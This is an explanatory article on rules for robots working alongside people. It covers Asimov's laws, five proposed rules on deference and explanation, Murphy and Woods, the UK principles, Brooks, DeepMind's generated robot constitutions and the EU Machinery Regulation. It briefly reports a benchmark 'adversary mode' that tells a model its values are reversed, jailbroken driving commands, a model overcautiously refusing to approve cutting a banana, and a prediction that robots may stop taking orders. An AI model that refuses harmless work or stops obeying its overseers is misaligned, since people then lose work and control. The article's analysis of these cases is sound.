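# Rules for robots that work alongside people: deference, comprehensibility and explanation

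## Asimov's laws and five rules for working with people

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots share space, tasks and decisions. One of its oldest questions is what rules a robot should follow when it works with people. The most famous answer comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws for robots put preventing harm first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Robot designers, and researchers who study teams of people and machines, have since proposed a different kind of rule. They say a robot should accept direction from the people it works with, behave in ways they can foresee, use procedures they can follow, report what matters and give reasons they can understand.

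### What "alongside" covers

A robot works alongside people if they can enter its space while it runs, or if they have to wait for it to do its work before they can do theirs. A welding robot meets neither condition if it runs behind a locked fence and its output goes to a warehouse. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, distinguishes three arrangements. People and robots coexist when they share a space but not a task. They cooperate when they pursue one goal through separate tasks, and collaborate when they divide one task between them, as when both lift and position a heavy object.

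Three cases show how robots work alongside people. A robot arm at a factory bench cooperates with an assembly worker when it picks parts from a tray and lays them within reach, and collaborates when it holds up a heavy housing while the worker drives in the bolts. A hospital delivery robot carries medicines and samples between wards. Most of the people it meets only pass it in a corridor, but a nurse two floors up may be waiting for its load. *Editorial WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade association, pictures one such robot, TIAGo Delivery, with the healthcare team at Hospital de Badalona. A search robot crawls into a collapsed building and sends pictures to a rescue crew outside. The robot and crew share a goal but hardly any space, so misunderstandings matter more there than collisions.

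Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, including fenced ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms with built-in limits on power and force, meant for benches shared with people. They made up nearly 12% of new installations in 2024, at more than 64,500 units, according to federation data reported in Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*. Even cobots mostly coexist with workers, EU-OSHA notes, doing their own job in the shared space or taking turns. Delivery robots sell faster, while rescue robots are rare by comparison. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that 117,500 transport and logistics robots were sold in 2025, though that class covers far more than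 hospital robots.

### The laws and their order

Asimov first set out all three laws together in "Runaround", a short story of 1942. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not hurt a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must do what people order, unless the order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself in existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

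The exceptions rank the laws. If someone orders the hospital robot to drive on through a corridor where a patient has fallen, it must refuse under the First Law. If someone orders it into a flooded basement that will ruin its motors, it must go, because obedience ranks above survival. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. No amount of danger to the robot can therefore outweigh even a trivial order.

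Four decades later, in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov had two robots, Daneel and Giskard, arrive at a Zeroth Law, under which a robot must not harm humanity or let humanity come to harm through inaction. It is numbered zero because lower-numbered laws take precedence. The new law allows a robot to hurt one person for the sake of humanity, which the First Law had forbidden. Giskard acts on it, and uncertainty over whether humanity will benefit destroys the robot's brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel concedes that robots could never apply the law in practice, because one can judge an injury to a person but humanity is an abstraction.

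Another of the stories, "Little Lost Robot", comes closer to an ordinary shared workplace. Its robots work with people who spend short periods near low-level radiation. The doses are safe for the people but ruin the robots, which keep rushing in to "rescue" their colleagues. The managers respond by cutting the clause about inaction from the First Law. This creates a worse problem, because a robot could now let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. The people knew that the doses were safe, but ordering the robots to stay away would not have worked, because obedience ranks below the prevention of harm.

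### How "Runaround" goes wrong

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are stationed on Mercury and need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a pool several miles away. He gives the order casually, without mentioning that their lives depend on it. Speedy is an expensive new model, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. Gas near the pool can destroy the robot.

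On a lexical reading there would be no story: an order outranks self-protection, so Speedy would walk into the gas. Asimov's robots work differently. Each law produces a drive with a certain strength, and the drives add up. The story has no equations, but the mechanism is easy to write down. Let *s* be the pull of the order, which is weak and the same everywhere. Let *d*(*r*) be the push of self-protection at a distance *r* from the pool, which grows as the robot gets nearer. Far away, *s* is larger than *d*(*r*) and Speedy advances. Close in, *d*(*r*) is larger and Speedy retreats. At one distance in between, *r\**, the two are equal:

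*d*(*r\**) = *s*

The points at that distance form a ring around the pool, and Speedy goes round and round it.

Both causes are needed to produce the ring. A more urgent order would have raised *s* above anything the gas could produce, and a Third Law of normal strength would have kept *d* too low to stop the robot. The same model explains why the engineers' first remedy, releasing more gas to drive Speedy back to them, fails. The gas raises *d* everywhere, so the balance point moves outward, and Speedy settles into a wider ring until the extra gas clears. As The Conversation recounts, the men free the robot by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law, a drive that outweighs the other two. When they send Speedy for selenium again, they make the stakes clear in the order.

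### What the laws leave out

The three laws rank harm, obedience and self-preservation, but they don't require a robot to make itself understood. Speedy breaks no law when it fails to report the gas, circles for hours without explanation, and recites comic verse when the engineers reach it. They have to deduce the problem from its track on a map, although the robot could have explained it in a sentence.

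Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, but it did not require Speedy to report the gas, even though silence put the men in danger. The law takes effect only once a robot has recognised a threat to a person, and Speedy did not know that anyone was in danger. The men knew that, but they did not know about the gas. To bring the two pieces of information together, a duty to report has to apply before either side knows that harm is coming, so it cannot come from the First Law.

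Asimov later defended the laws as only restating what people expect of any tool, which is to be safe, do its job and stay in one piece. That seems right for a hammer, which doesn't need to report anything because the person holding it sees everything it does. But a machine that chooses its next action several miles away, or under a collapsed floor, does need to report, because the people working with it can't see what it is doing.

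The ranking also has critics. An article in The Conversation describes a care robot whose elderly owner wants to go for a steep walk. The First Law requires the robot to interfere because the owner might fall, but the article argues that the robot should stand back because a competent adult may accept the risk of a minor injury. The Second Law has a different gap, since it covers orders from any human being, including a visitor who tells the hospital robot to open its medicine drawer.

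### Five rules for shared work

The following five rules address what the laws omit. No single document states all five, and they condense proposals from many sources, including safety standards, professional codes, experiments with robots, research on human-machine teams (people and machines whose tasks depend on one another), and the alternative laws that the researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods published in 2009.

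1. Defer to human control: a robot accepts direction, correction and stopping from the people who have the authority to give them.
2. Behave predictably: a robot acts as someone who knows its goal would expect.
3. Use procedures partners can follow: a robot works by methods that the people involved can keep track of with the knowledge and time they have.
4. Report: a robot tells its partners, without waiting for a question, what they need to know about its state, progress, intentions and limits.
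5. Give reasons: a robot can explain, in terms its partners understand, why it did or will do one thing rather than another.

Any one of the five rules would have changed the events on Mercury. If Speedy had deferred to the men, it would have stopped circling the pool and come back as soon as they got close enough to call it. If it had been predictable, it would have fetched the selenium or come home without it, as anyone would expect of a robot on an errand. If it had followed a procedure its partners could understand, such as "turn back if the gas passes this level", Donovan would have known beforehand what could interrupt the trip, without needing to know that a casual tone of voice weakened the order. If it had reported the gas at the pool, the men would have learned of it while they still had hours to spare. And if it had explained that the order seemed unimportant and the gas seemed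 serious, Donovan would have repeated the order more forcefully, which would have been enough to fix the problem.

The rule about deference resembles Asimov's Second Law but differs in two ways. The Second Law requires a robot to carry out an order as spoken, whoever gives it. Deference is owed only to people with authority over the task, so the robot does not give medicines to the hospital visitor. Deference also requires a robot to let itself be stopped. Under Asimov's ranking of the laws, a robot that expects harm to follow if it stops must carry on, however mistaken it is, as the robots in "Little Lost Robot" do.

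### Mental models

Donovan made a reasonable mistake. He believed that a robot carries out any order it hears, and he had no idea that his tone fixed the order's strength. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a person's beliefs about how a robot works, what it knows and what it will do. A mental model has to be good enough to predict the robot's behavior in the situations that come up, but it need not be complete. Hardly anyone who works with a robot arm could describe its control software. Powell eventually formed a better model than Donovan's, and he staked his life on the prediction that Speedy would abandon everything else to save him.

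Real workplaces have less dramatic versions of the same problem. A worker at the shared bench may believe that the arm stops whenever a hand comes near, when it stops only for hands that its sensors detect. EU-OSHA lists workers' incomplete understanding of a robot's behaviour, limitations and emergency procedures among the hazards of collaborative work. It also lists too little trust, which may follow a run of false alarms and leaves people anxious and distracted, and too much trust, which makes them less watchful.

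Much of the case for the five rules is that people need an accurate mental model of the robot they work with. Predictable behaviour and simple procedures make that model easy to acquire. Reports keep it up to date, and an explanation can correct it after the robot does something unexpected. Deference is for when the model turns out to be wrong and nobody has time to correct it.

### Rules for robots and rules for their makers

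Some rules describe what a robot's program does, and others describe what people must do when they build, install or use the robot. The two are easy to confuse because both are written as statements about robots. EU-OSHA's guidance on cobots has examples of each. The requirement that an operator be able to stop the arm with a single action is a duty on the people who design the workplace. The arm needs a working stop button, but its program needs no rule about it. Some arms also follow a rule about distance, in which the control system measures how far away the operator is and halts the arm when the gap gets too small. People still choose the gap, based on the speeds of the robot and operator, the braking time and the accuracy of the sensors.

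Asimov's laws apply only to robots, so, as The Conversation points out, a person who directs a military drone cannot break them. In the Mercury story, Donovan gave a vague order and the manufacturer altered the balance between two laws, but neither did anything wrong under the laws.

The five rules, as worded above, are also rules for the robot, but each depends on work by its makers. A robot cannot report a fault that none of its sensors can detect. It cannot explain a decision if its software kept no record of how the robot reached it, and its deference is useless if the operator cannot reach the emergency stop. How much the robot itself has to do varies with the job. At the bench, engineers can make an arm largely predictable in advance by keeping it slow and marking out its path, and the arm's program does not need to include anything about what people expect. The makers of a search robot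 cannot foresee what it will meet under the rubble, so the robot's own program has to pick out, from everything its sensors register, the few things the crew needs to hear.

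## Rules written for real robots since Asimov

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people and automated systems work together, published a critique of Asimov's three laws and proposed three replacements. Research councils, robot makers and lawmakers have since written their own rules. Most of these rules bind the people who build, sell and use robots.

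### Murphy and Woods on Asimov's laws

Murphy and Woods objected that Asimov's laws assume functional morality and ignore operational morality, a distinction they took from *Moral Machines*, a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Functional morality assumes that a robot perceives and reasons well enough to make its own moral decisions. Operational morality ties a robot's actions to the decisions of the people who invent, buy, deploy and handle it. If the hospital robot knocks over a patient, the functional view is that the robot chose badly, while the operational view is that an engineer may have set the speed too high or a supervisor may have failed to stop the machine.

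They thought the First Law was already out of date, since armies were putting weapons on robots. They also thought no robot could follow it, because robots could not infallibly recognise people, grasp their intentions or interpret a scene. Many robots of the time detected people only by heat or motion, which works in restricted settings.

Murphy and Woods's most serious objection to the First Law was that it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people treat the robot as a device and look for the person who set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. They added that responsibility involves an exchange in which people expect to have to justify their conduct and face consequences if the justification is poor. A robot would have to take part in that exchange to count as a moral agent.

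Murphy and Woods argued against the Second Law that a robot cannot obey orders it does not understand, and that open-ended conversation was still out of reach for AI. People also give directions through gesture, posture and tone, and experienced teams use shorthand that outsiders cannot follow. But Murphy and Woods found a useful idea close to the law, that robots should take notice of people. They wondered whether a robot in a hospital corridor should only avoid hitting people or should also say "excuse me" or nod its camera.

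Murphy and Woods complained that real robots follow the Third Law too little. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner detects stairs, yet many expensive robots cannot protect themselves. The makers of bomb-disposal robots leave all safety to a remote operator, who works through a delayed link and may be tired or overloaded. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known of a remedy, called guarded motion, since the 1960s. A person drives, but the software blocks dangerous moves unless the driver explicitly orders them. Murphy and Woods suspected that the cost of extra sensors kept guarded motion from spreading, because customers are overconfident that nothing unusual will happen.

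### Their three replacements

In paraphrase, Murphy and Woods proposed these laws:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as their roles require.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and in keeping with the other two laws.

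The law on deployment applies to people. In practice, Murphy and Woods wrote, robots should return home if they lose their radio signal, stop if they lose their position, and carry recorders like those in aircraft. Their developers should have a safety plan and checklists. A developer cannot excuse an accident by calling it unpredictable, because disturbances of some kind are virtually certain even when nobody can foresee the details. Murphy and Woods faulted roboticists for preferring to ask forgiveness afterwards rather than permission beforehand. In 1995, for example, a team from Carnegie Mellon University tried to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the permits, and the authorities stopped them in Kansas.

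The law on roles replaces obedience with what Murphy and Woods called responsiveness. A robot might ignore a hacker, but politely ask someone who gives an order beyond their authority to have a superior confirm it. That would be a sensible answer to the hospital visitor who wants the medicine drawer open. Roles also affect how a robot communicates. It might use ordinary speech with a passer-by, and body position or gestures with a trained team.

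Under the law on self-protection, a robot should be able to save itself without waiting for permission, and should then pass control to someone who can deal with the problem. Speedy, following this law, would have backed away from the gas and handed the decision to the men. The law also means that people may not always have complete control, which Asimov's ranking would forbid. Murphy and Woods gave the example of aircraft whose software overrides some of the pilot's commands when there is too little time for a person to react. Designers therefore have to work out beforehand which situations call for a handover and who should take over.

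The replacement laws cover deference more fully than the five rules do, but explanation less fully. They tie authority to roles and provide for its transfer, but they do not require a robot to give reasons. Murphy and Woods noted the irony that their laws move responsibility from robots to people yet need more capable robots, since a robot must recognise roles and judge when to hand over.

Advances in AI have made the claims about language outdated, and largely those about perception too. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 dismissed Asimov's laws as impossible to program because "they are in English". Engineers can now give rules in English directly to a vision-language model, a program that takes in pictures and text and can direct a robot. Such models interpret unfamiliar scenes and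 hold open-ended conversations, but they still make mistakes. In one live test, a model refused to approve cutting a banana because it classed the fruit as fragile. The argument about responsibility still holds, because a robot remains a product with an owner and a manufacturer however well it perceives its surroundings.

### The UK principles

A British group took the argument about responsibility further. In September 2010 two research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, held a workshop for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, set out the five principles that the group had first put online in 2011. In paraphrase:

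1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People, and not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and should make it plain that they are machines.
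5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

None of the five rules is an instruction to a robot. The group thought Asimov's laws were unworkable because a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and even people get confused by instructions. But it rejected them mainly because they treat robots "as if they were people", when any real law has to bind the humans who design and use robots.

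Joanna Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, writes that the group that wrote the principles meant the first three as corrections of Asimov's laws. A limit on designing weapons replaces the ban on harm, compliance with the law replaces obedience to orders, and product safety replaces the robot's duty to protect itself. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build in "self-defence", such as an electric shock for vandals.

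The principle about deception has no counterpart in Asimov. Bryson reports that the academics agreed strikingly that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them. For instance, a manufacturer could claim that a toy companion has needs so that an attached owner spends more on it. For the principle about responsibility, the group preferred to treat a robot like a car, which has a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like a dog or cat, which needs no registered owner.

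Cheng and Robinson (2017) criticised the principles as overlapping, probably insufficient and out of touch with the real ethical challenges of future robotics research. The principles also do not cover most of shared work. The hospital robot could satisfy all five and still stop without warning in front of a nurse. They require transparency about what a robot is, but not about what it is about to do, which a nurse in a hurry needs to know. The five laws of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, an American adaptation published by Robohub, come slightly closer to meeting that need. They add that robots should be reliable and should not misrepresent their capabilities.

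Other writers have also proposed laws of robotics that apply to people rather than robots. Alan Finkel, speaking as Australia's Chief Scientist (2019), offered four. An essay from Brooklyn Law School proposes four for the people who build robots, and gives a reason for distrusting short universal laws. Self-driving vehicles could prevent many thousands of deaths but also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and Asimov's First Law does not settle whether losing a job counts as harm. In August 2026, Finkel published three laws for AI in the Guardian, modelled on Asimov's. One prompt was Elon Musk's prediction that robots run by AI may eventually stop taking orders, according to a summary in AInauten News' *One of science fiction’s greatest writers warned us about a AI* (2026).

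### Brooks on people's agency

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Rodney Brooks draws on his experience of selling robots in large numbers, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His second law is that robots sharing a space with people must not reduce people's agency, meaning their ability to do what they need to do. He stresses that this matters most when a robot fails, as every robot sometimes will.

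Brooks gives examples from hospitals and city streets. A robot that carries dirty sheets and dishes is supposed to save nurses work, but it can block a critically ill patient's trolley if it doesn't detect the emergency and move aside. Hospital robots also wait in front of lift doors, where people need to get in and out. Driverless cars have stopped at the scene of a fire, sometimes on top of the hoses. Firefighters couldn't move the cars or communicate with them, though they could have talked to a human driver and pressed them to cooperate.

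These are observations, not measurements, but they show a gap in a simple rule of deference. A remote operator at the company that ran the stranded car could direct it, but the people on the spot could not, and they had to wait until the operator paid attention. A robot can thus obey its official controller and still leave everyone around it helpless. Murphy and Woods's law on roles covers this case better than a rule of obedience does, because a firefighter's role entitles them to a response whether or not they own the car.

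Brooks's first law is that a robot's appearance leads people to expect certain abilities, and that the robot must meet or slightly exceed those expectations. The Roomba's handle shows buyers that they can pick it up, and nothing about its flat disc suggests that it climbs stairs, so they have a roughly accurate idea of what it can do before they switch it on. His third law is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and about ten more for each additional nine (99.99%, then 99.999%). If that is right, people will be working beside imperfect robots for a long time, and rules about failure will matter as much as rules about normal operation.

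### Robot constitutions

Vision-language models let engineers address rules to the robot again. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such rules from examples of things that could go wrong, reasoning that a few general laws written by hand would give less practical guidance for particular settings.

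They generated the rules in four steps:

1. They took frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras.
2. A model proposed a change that would make the harmless scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator produced the new picture.
3. The model invented several contexts for each picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. Context matters because a demolition robot may reasonably pick up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg, while a robot butler clearing the table may not.
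4. The model wrote rules to prevent the undesirable actions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

This process yields thousands of overlapping rules. To merge them, a program goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and adding it would create no ethical conflict.

The researchers then revise the rules using a method they call auto-amending. A model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For Asimov's First Law, the model generated the case of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting would injure the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which allows the operation. After ten rounds, rules tend to become general and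 wordy.

People have the final say over a constitution, and the right edits depend on the workplace. A factory might add a rule that robots freeze whenever people are around, but a hospital may need its robots to keep working near people.

Several of the generated rules resemble the five rules. One constitution of 64 rules requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, ask when they are unclear, consult human supervisors about unfamiliar situations and report hazards. Another, of 306 lines, requires it to move slowly and predictably near people. Of these requirements, Asimov's laws include only the one about following instructions. The resemblance is weak evidence that the five rules are right, because the model that generated the constitutions was trained on human writing, which presumably included similar advice.

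### How the ASIMOV benchmark scores them

The researchers compared constitutions on test questions they named the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some questions pair a picture with an instruction. Others describe everyday accidents, which a model adapted from American emergency department reports. Still others present ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. In one example, a school custodian in a hurry has just mopped a hallway, and the model must judge whether leaving without putting up warning signs is acceptable. The evaluation set contains 2,273 such actions or instructions.

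A model with a constitution has to decide whether each instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of its judgements that agree with human ones, so guessing earns about 50%. The researchers also ran every test in an adversary mode. They told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still adhere strictly to its constitution. Whatever accuracy remains should then come from the written rules and not from the model's own values. The main score is the average of the two modes. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that Google DeepMind used for the comparison:

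| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best generated constitution beat Asimov's laws by about nine points on average but by less than three in normal mode. The difference was larger in adversary mode because a ban on "harm" lets a model with reversed values decide what harm is, while a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves it much less to decide. The figures for the model without rules are not quite comparable, since it had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, and adversary mode directly reverses that question.

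In normal mode, a two-rule constitution about acting as a good person, amended once, scored 88.8%, higher than any generated constitution in the table. Its score fell to 61.3% in adversary mode. Long lists of rules therefore seem to be useful mainly as a safeguard in case a model's own judgement fails. The best constitution runs to almost 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, which slows the model down and makes human review impractical. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower.

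Amending the constitutions raised one generated set from 68.7% to 80.6% on average, but lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and 67.7% after ten. In a separate test, the researchers used seven dangerous commands that attackers had tricked a self-driving system into giving. A checking model with a four-law version of Asimov's rules judged five of the seven correctly, and all seven after five rounds of amendments. Seven cases are too few to outweigh the losses on the larger benchmark.

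The benchmark tests judgements about pictures and descriptions, so a high score is not evidence that a worker can predict the robot's movements or understand its reports. In September 2025, Google DeepMind released an upgraded version that added video and new types of question. The scores in the table come from a 2024 model that Google has since replaced several times, and they are more useful for comparing sets of rules than for judging what robots can do now.

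### The EU Machinery Regulation

Binding law addresses manufacturers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a 2006 directive. Annex III of the regulation lists the health and safety requirements that machines on the EU market must meet.

One item in the annex closely resembles the rules on reporting and reasons. Where relevant, manufacturers of certain machines must adapt each machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". The item also calls for machines to respond to people adequately and appropriately through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. Murphy and Woods had asked for much the same in their law on roles.

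The duty covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's definitions do not include that phrase, although other annexes connect it with machine learning. A robot arm that repeats a fixed program presumably falls outside the duty. The duty is also owed only to operators, meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A patient who meets the delivery robot in a corridor is not an operator, and a nurse waiting for its load may not be one either. The duty appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing fatigue and stress. It concerns what the machine will do next, so it gives nobody a right to an explanation afterwards.

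The requirements on control are firmer. With a few exceptions, such as hand-held machines, every machine needs an emergency stop that works in all operating modes. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls, so only one person at a time can direct the machine but several can stop it. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Brooks takes a similar view. He accepts that most robots need a stop button, but thinks the people who built and sold the robot have failed if a customer ever feels the need to press it.

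Self-evolving machines must meet three further requirements:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe.
- Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software, and to keep the data for a year.

The record resembles the aircraft-style recorder that Murphy and Woods recommended, but its only purpose is to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The clause does not give access to a worker who wants to know why a robot arm swung towards them.

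Some duties that apply to ordinary machines also serve the five rules. A machine must not start unexpectedly. If the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine can start while someone is inside, it must first give a sound or light signal and leave people time to get out or prevent the start. The signal is a very simple form of reporting. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, which addresses one of Murphy and Woods's complaints about the robots of 2009. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so none of these duties would apply to a search robot designed specially for the police, though they would apply to one designed for a fire brigade.

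### Human oversight and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a more general rule about control. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

In July 2026, lawmakers changed how Article 14 applies to robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves machinery to a part of the AI Act's annexes where most of the act's requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly. The stated aim is to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect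 the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so the machinery rules should also require human oversight.

For about eighteen months, from January 2027 to August 2028, a robot maker may therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping and correction but not the fuller duty of oversight. The delay would be similar without the move, because the same law postpones the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The French occupational safety body EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the requirements to machines.

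### Technical standards

Engineers look to technical standards for ways to meet the goals these laws set. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot itself and another on its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition added guidance on collaborative work that was previously published in a separate document. It includes limiting the robot's force and keeping a safe distance between the robot and people. Both methods make the robot safer for a worker who misjudges what it will do, but neither requires the robot to explain its actions.

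IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, fills part of that gap. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public. For users, the lower levels consist of documentation and interactive training. At level three the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level four the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level five the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs. A developer or customer can choose the level that suits a product, so the standard is more a scale than a minimum. Unlike the Machinery Regulation's clause on planned actions, it covers explanations after the event.

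### Which of the five rules each set contains

The table below compares these sets of rules with Asimov's laws. "Partly" means that a set covers only some people, machines or situations, or serves the rule's purpose without stating the rule. The row for constitutions draws on several generated examples, and any one of them may not contain every rule.

Deference is the most widely shared of the five rules, though the sets differ on who may give directions and when a robot may override them. Requirements that robots give reasons appear mostly in recent documents. No set fully covers procedures that partners can follow. The closest are Murphy and Woods's planned handovers, the Machinery Regulation's requirement for interfaces that suit the operator, the AI Act's requirement that overseers understand a system's limits, and the training material in IEEE 7001.

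| Set of rules | Addressed to | Defer | Be predictable | Followable procedures | Report | Give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Robots | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Murphy and Woods's laws | People who deploy robots; robots | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| UK principles, from Boden and colleagues | Designers, makers and users | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brooks's laws | Makers and sellers | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
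| Generated constitutions, from Sermanet and colleagues | The model that directs the robot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Machinery Regulation of the European Union | Manufacturers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Makers and installers | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Designers | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

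## What teamwork asks of a machine

Most of the rule sets above state what a robot or its maker must do without explaining why people need it. Research on teams helps explain why. People who share work need to predict, redirect and inform one another, so a machine that takes over part of the work must make this possible too. Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich made this argument in 2004, five years before Woods and Robin Murphy proposed their alternative laws, and listed ten challenges for engineers who want automation to be a "team player".

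### Joint activity and common ground

Klein and colleagues define joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with one another. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are engaged in it. The worker and the robot arm at the factory bench would be too, if the arm could do its share of the coordinating. Joint activity has four requirements:

- The partners agree to work together, usually without saying so. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact.
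- Each partner can predict the others well enough to plan around them.
- Each partner can redirect the others as conditions and priorities change.
- The partners have common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

The Basic Compact commits people to putting the shared goal ahead of some of their own short-term aims, repairing misunderstandings when they notice them, and telling the others if they intend to drop out. Drivers have such a compact about the rules of the road. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break it, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is no longer predictable.

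Common ground takes more than access to the same information. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander had to call one staff member to find out whether that person had seen it. A rescue crew has the same difficulty with a search robot if the operator sends a new map and gets no sign that the robot is using it.

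Members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through long experience. Organisations with high staff turnover make up for the lack of that experience with explicit procedures. A hospital ward is more like these organisations because the nurses who meet the delivery robot change with every shift, which is a reason to give the robot simple, fixed routines.

### The ten challenges

Klein and colleagues did not sort their challenges by the five rules, but most of them fit under one:

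| Rule | Challenges that support it |
|---|---|
| Defer to human control | Be directable; negotiate goals; plan collaboratively, treating every plan as provisional |
| Behave predictably | Be predictable to partners, and able to predict them |
| Use procedures partners can follow | Help keep down the costs of coordination |
| Report | Keep the Basic Compact, which includes signalling failure; reveal status and intentions; help to manage attention |
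| Give reasons | Reveal status and intentions (in part) |
| No matching rule | Model partners' intentions and actions; interpret partners' signals |

Support for giving reasons is limited and comes mainly from an example about airliners, whose most automated flight systems sometimes left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Support for followable procedures is also indirect. Klein and colleagues wanted machines to conform to operators' needs rather than make operators adapt. They also favoured policies, explicit limits that people can set and change while a machine runs, without editing its code. A ward manager might use one to keep the delivery robot out of a corridor during visiting hours.

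The five rules cover what people need to know about the robot, but the bottom row of the table shows that they omit the information the robot needs about people. A robot arm could follow all five rules and still hand a worker the next part while the worker is struggling with the previous one. In 2004, few machines could detect signs that a person was struggling. Today's vision-language models can interpret many of these signs, so the omission is harder to justify on technical grounds.

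### From teamwork to the rules

The argument that leads from teamwork to the five rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Partners whose tasks depend on each other must be able to foresee, redirect and update one another.
2. People cannot work out what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place.
3. Therefore, designers must build the machine so that people can foresee, redirect and understand it.

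How much partners must predict about each other depends on how closely their tasks are connected. In a discussion recorded in the National Academies' *Common Challenges and Breakthroughs*, the roboticist Manuela Veloso observed that a person may not need to monitor or understand a robot at all if they trust it to ask for help when necessary. This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because the person still has to predict that the robot will ask in time, and the request is itself a report. The need to redirect a machine also has limits, since an airbag has to inflate before a person could react.

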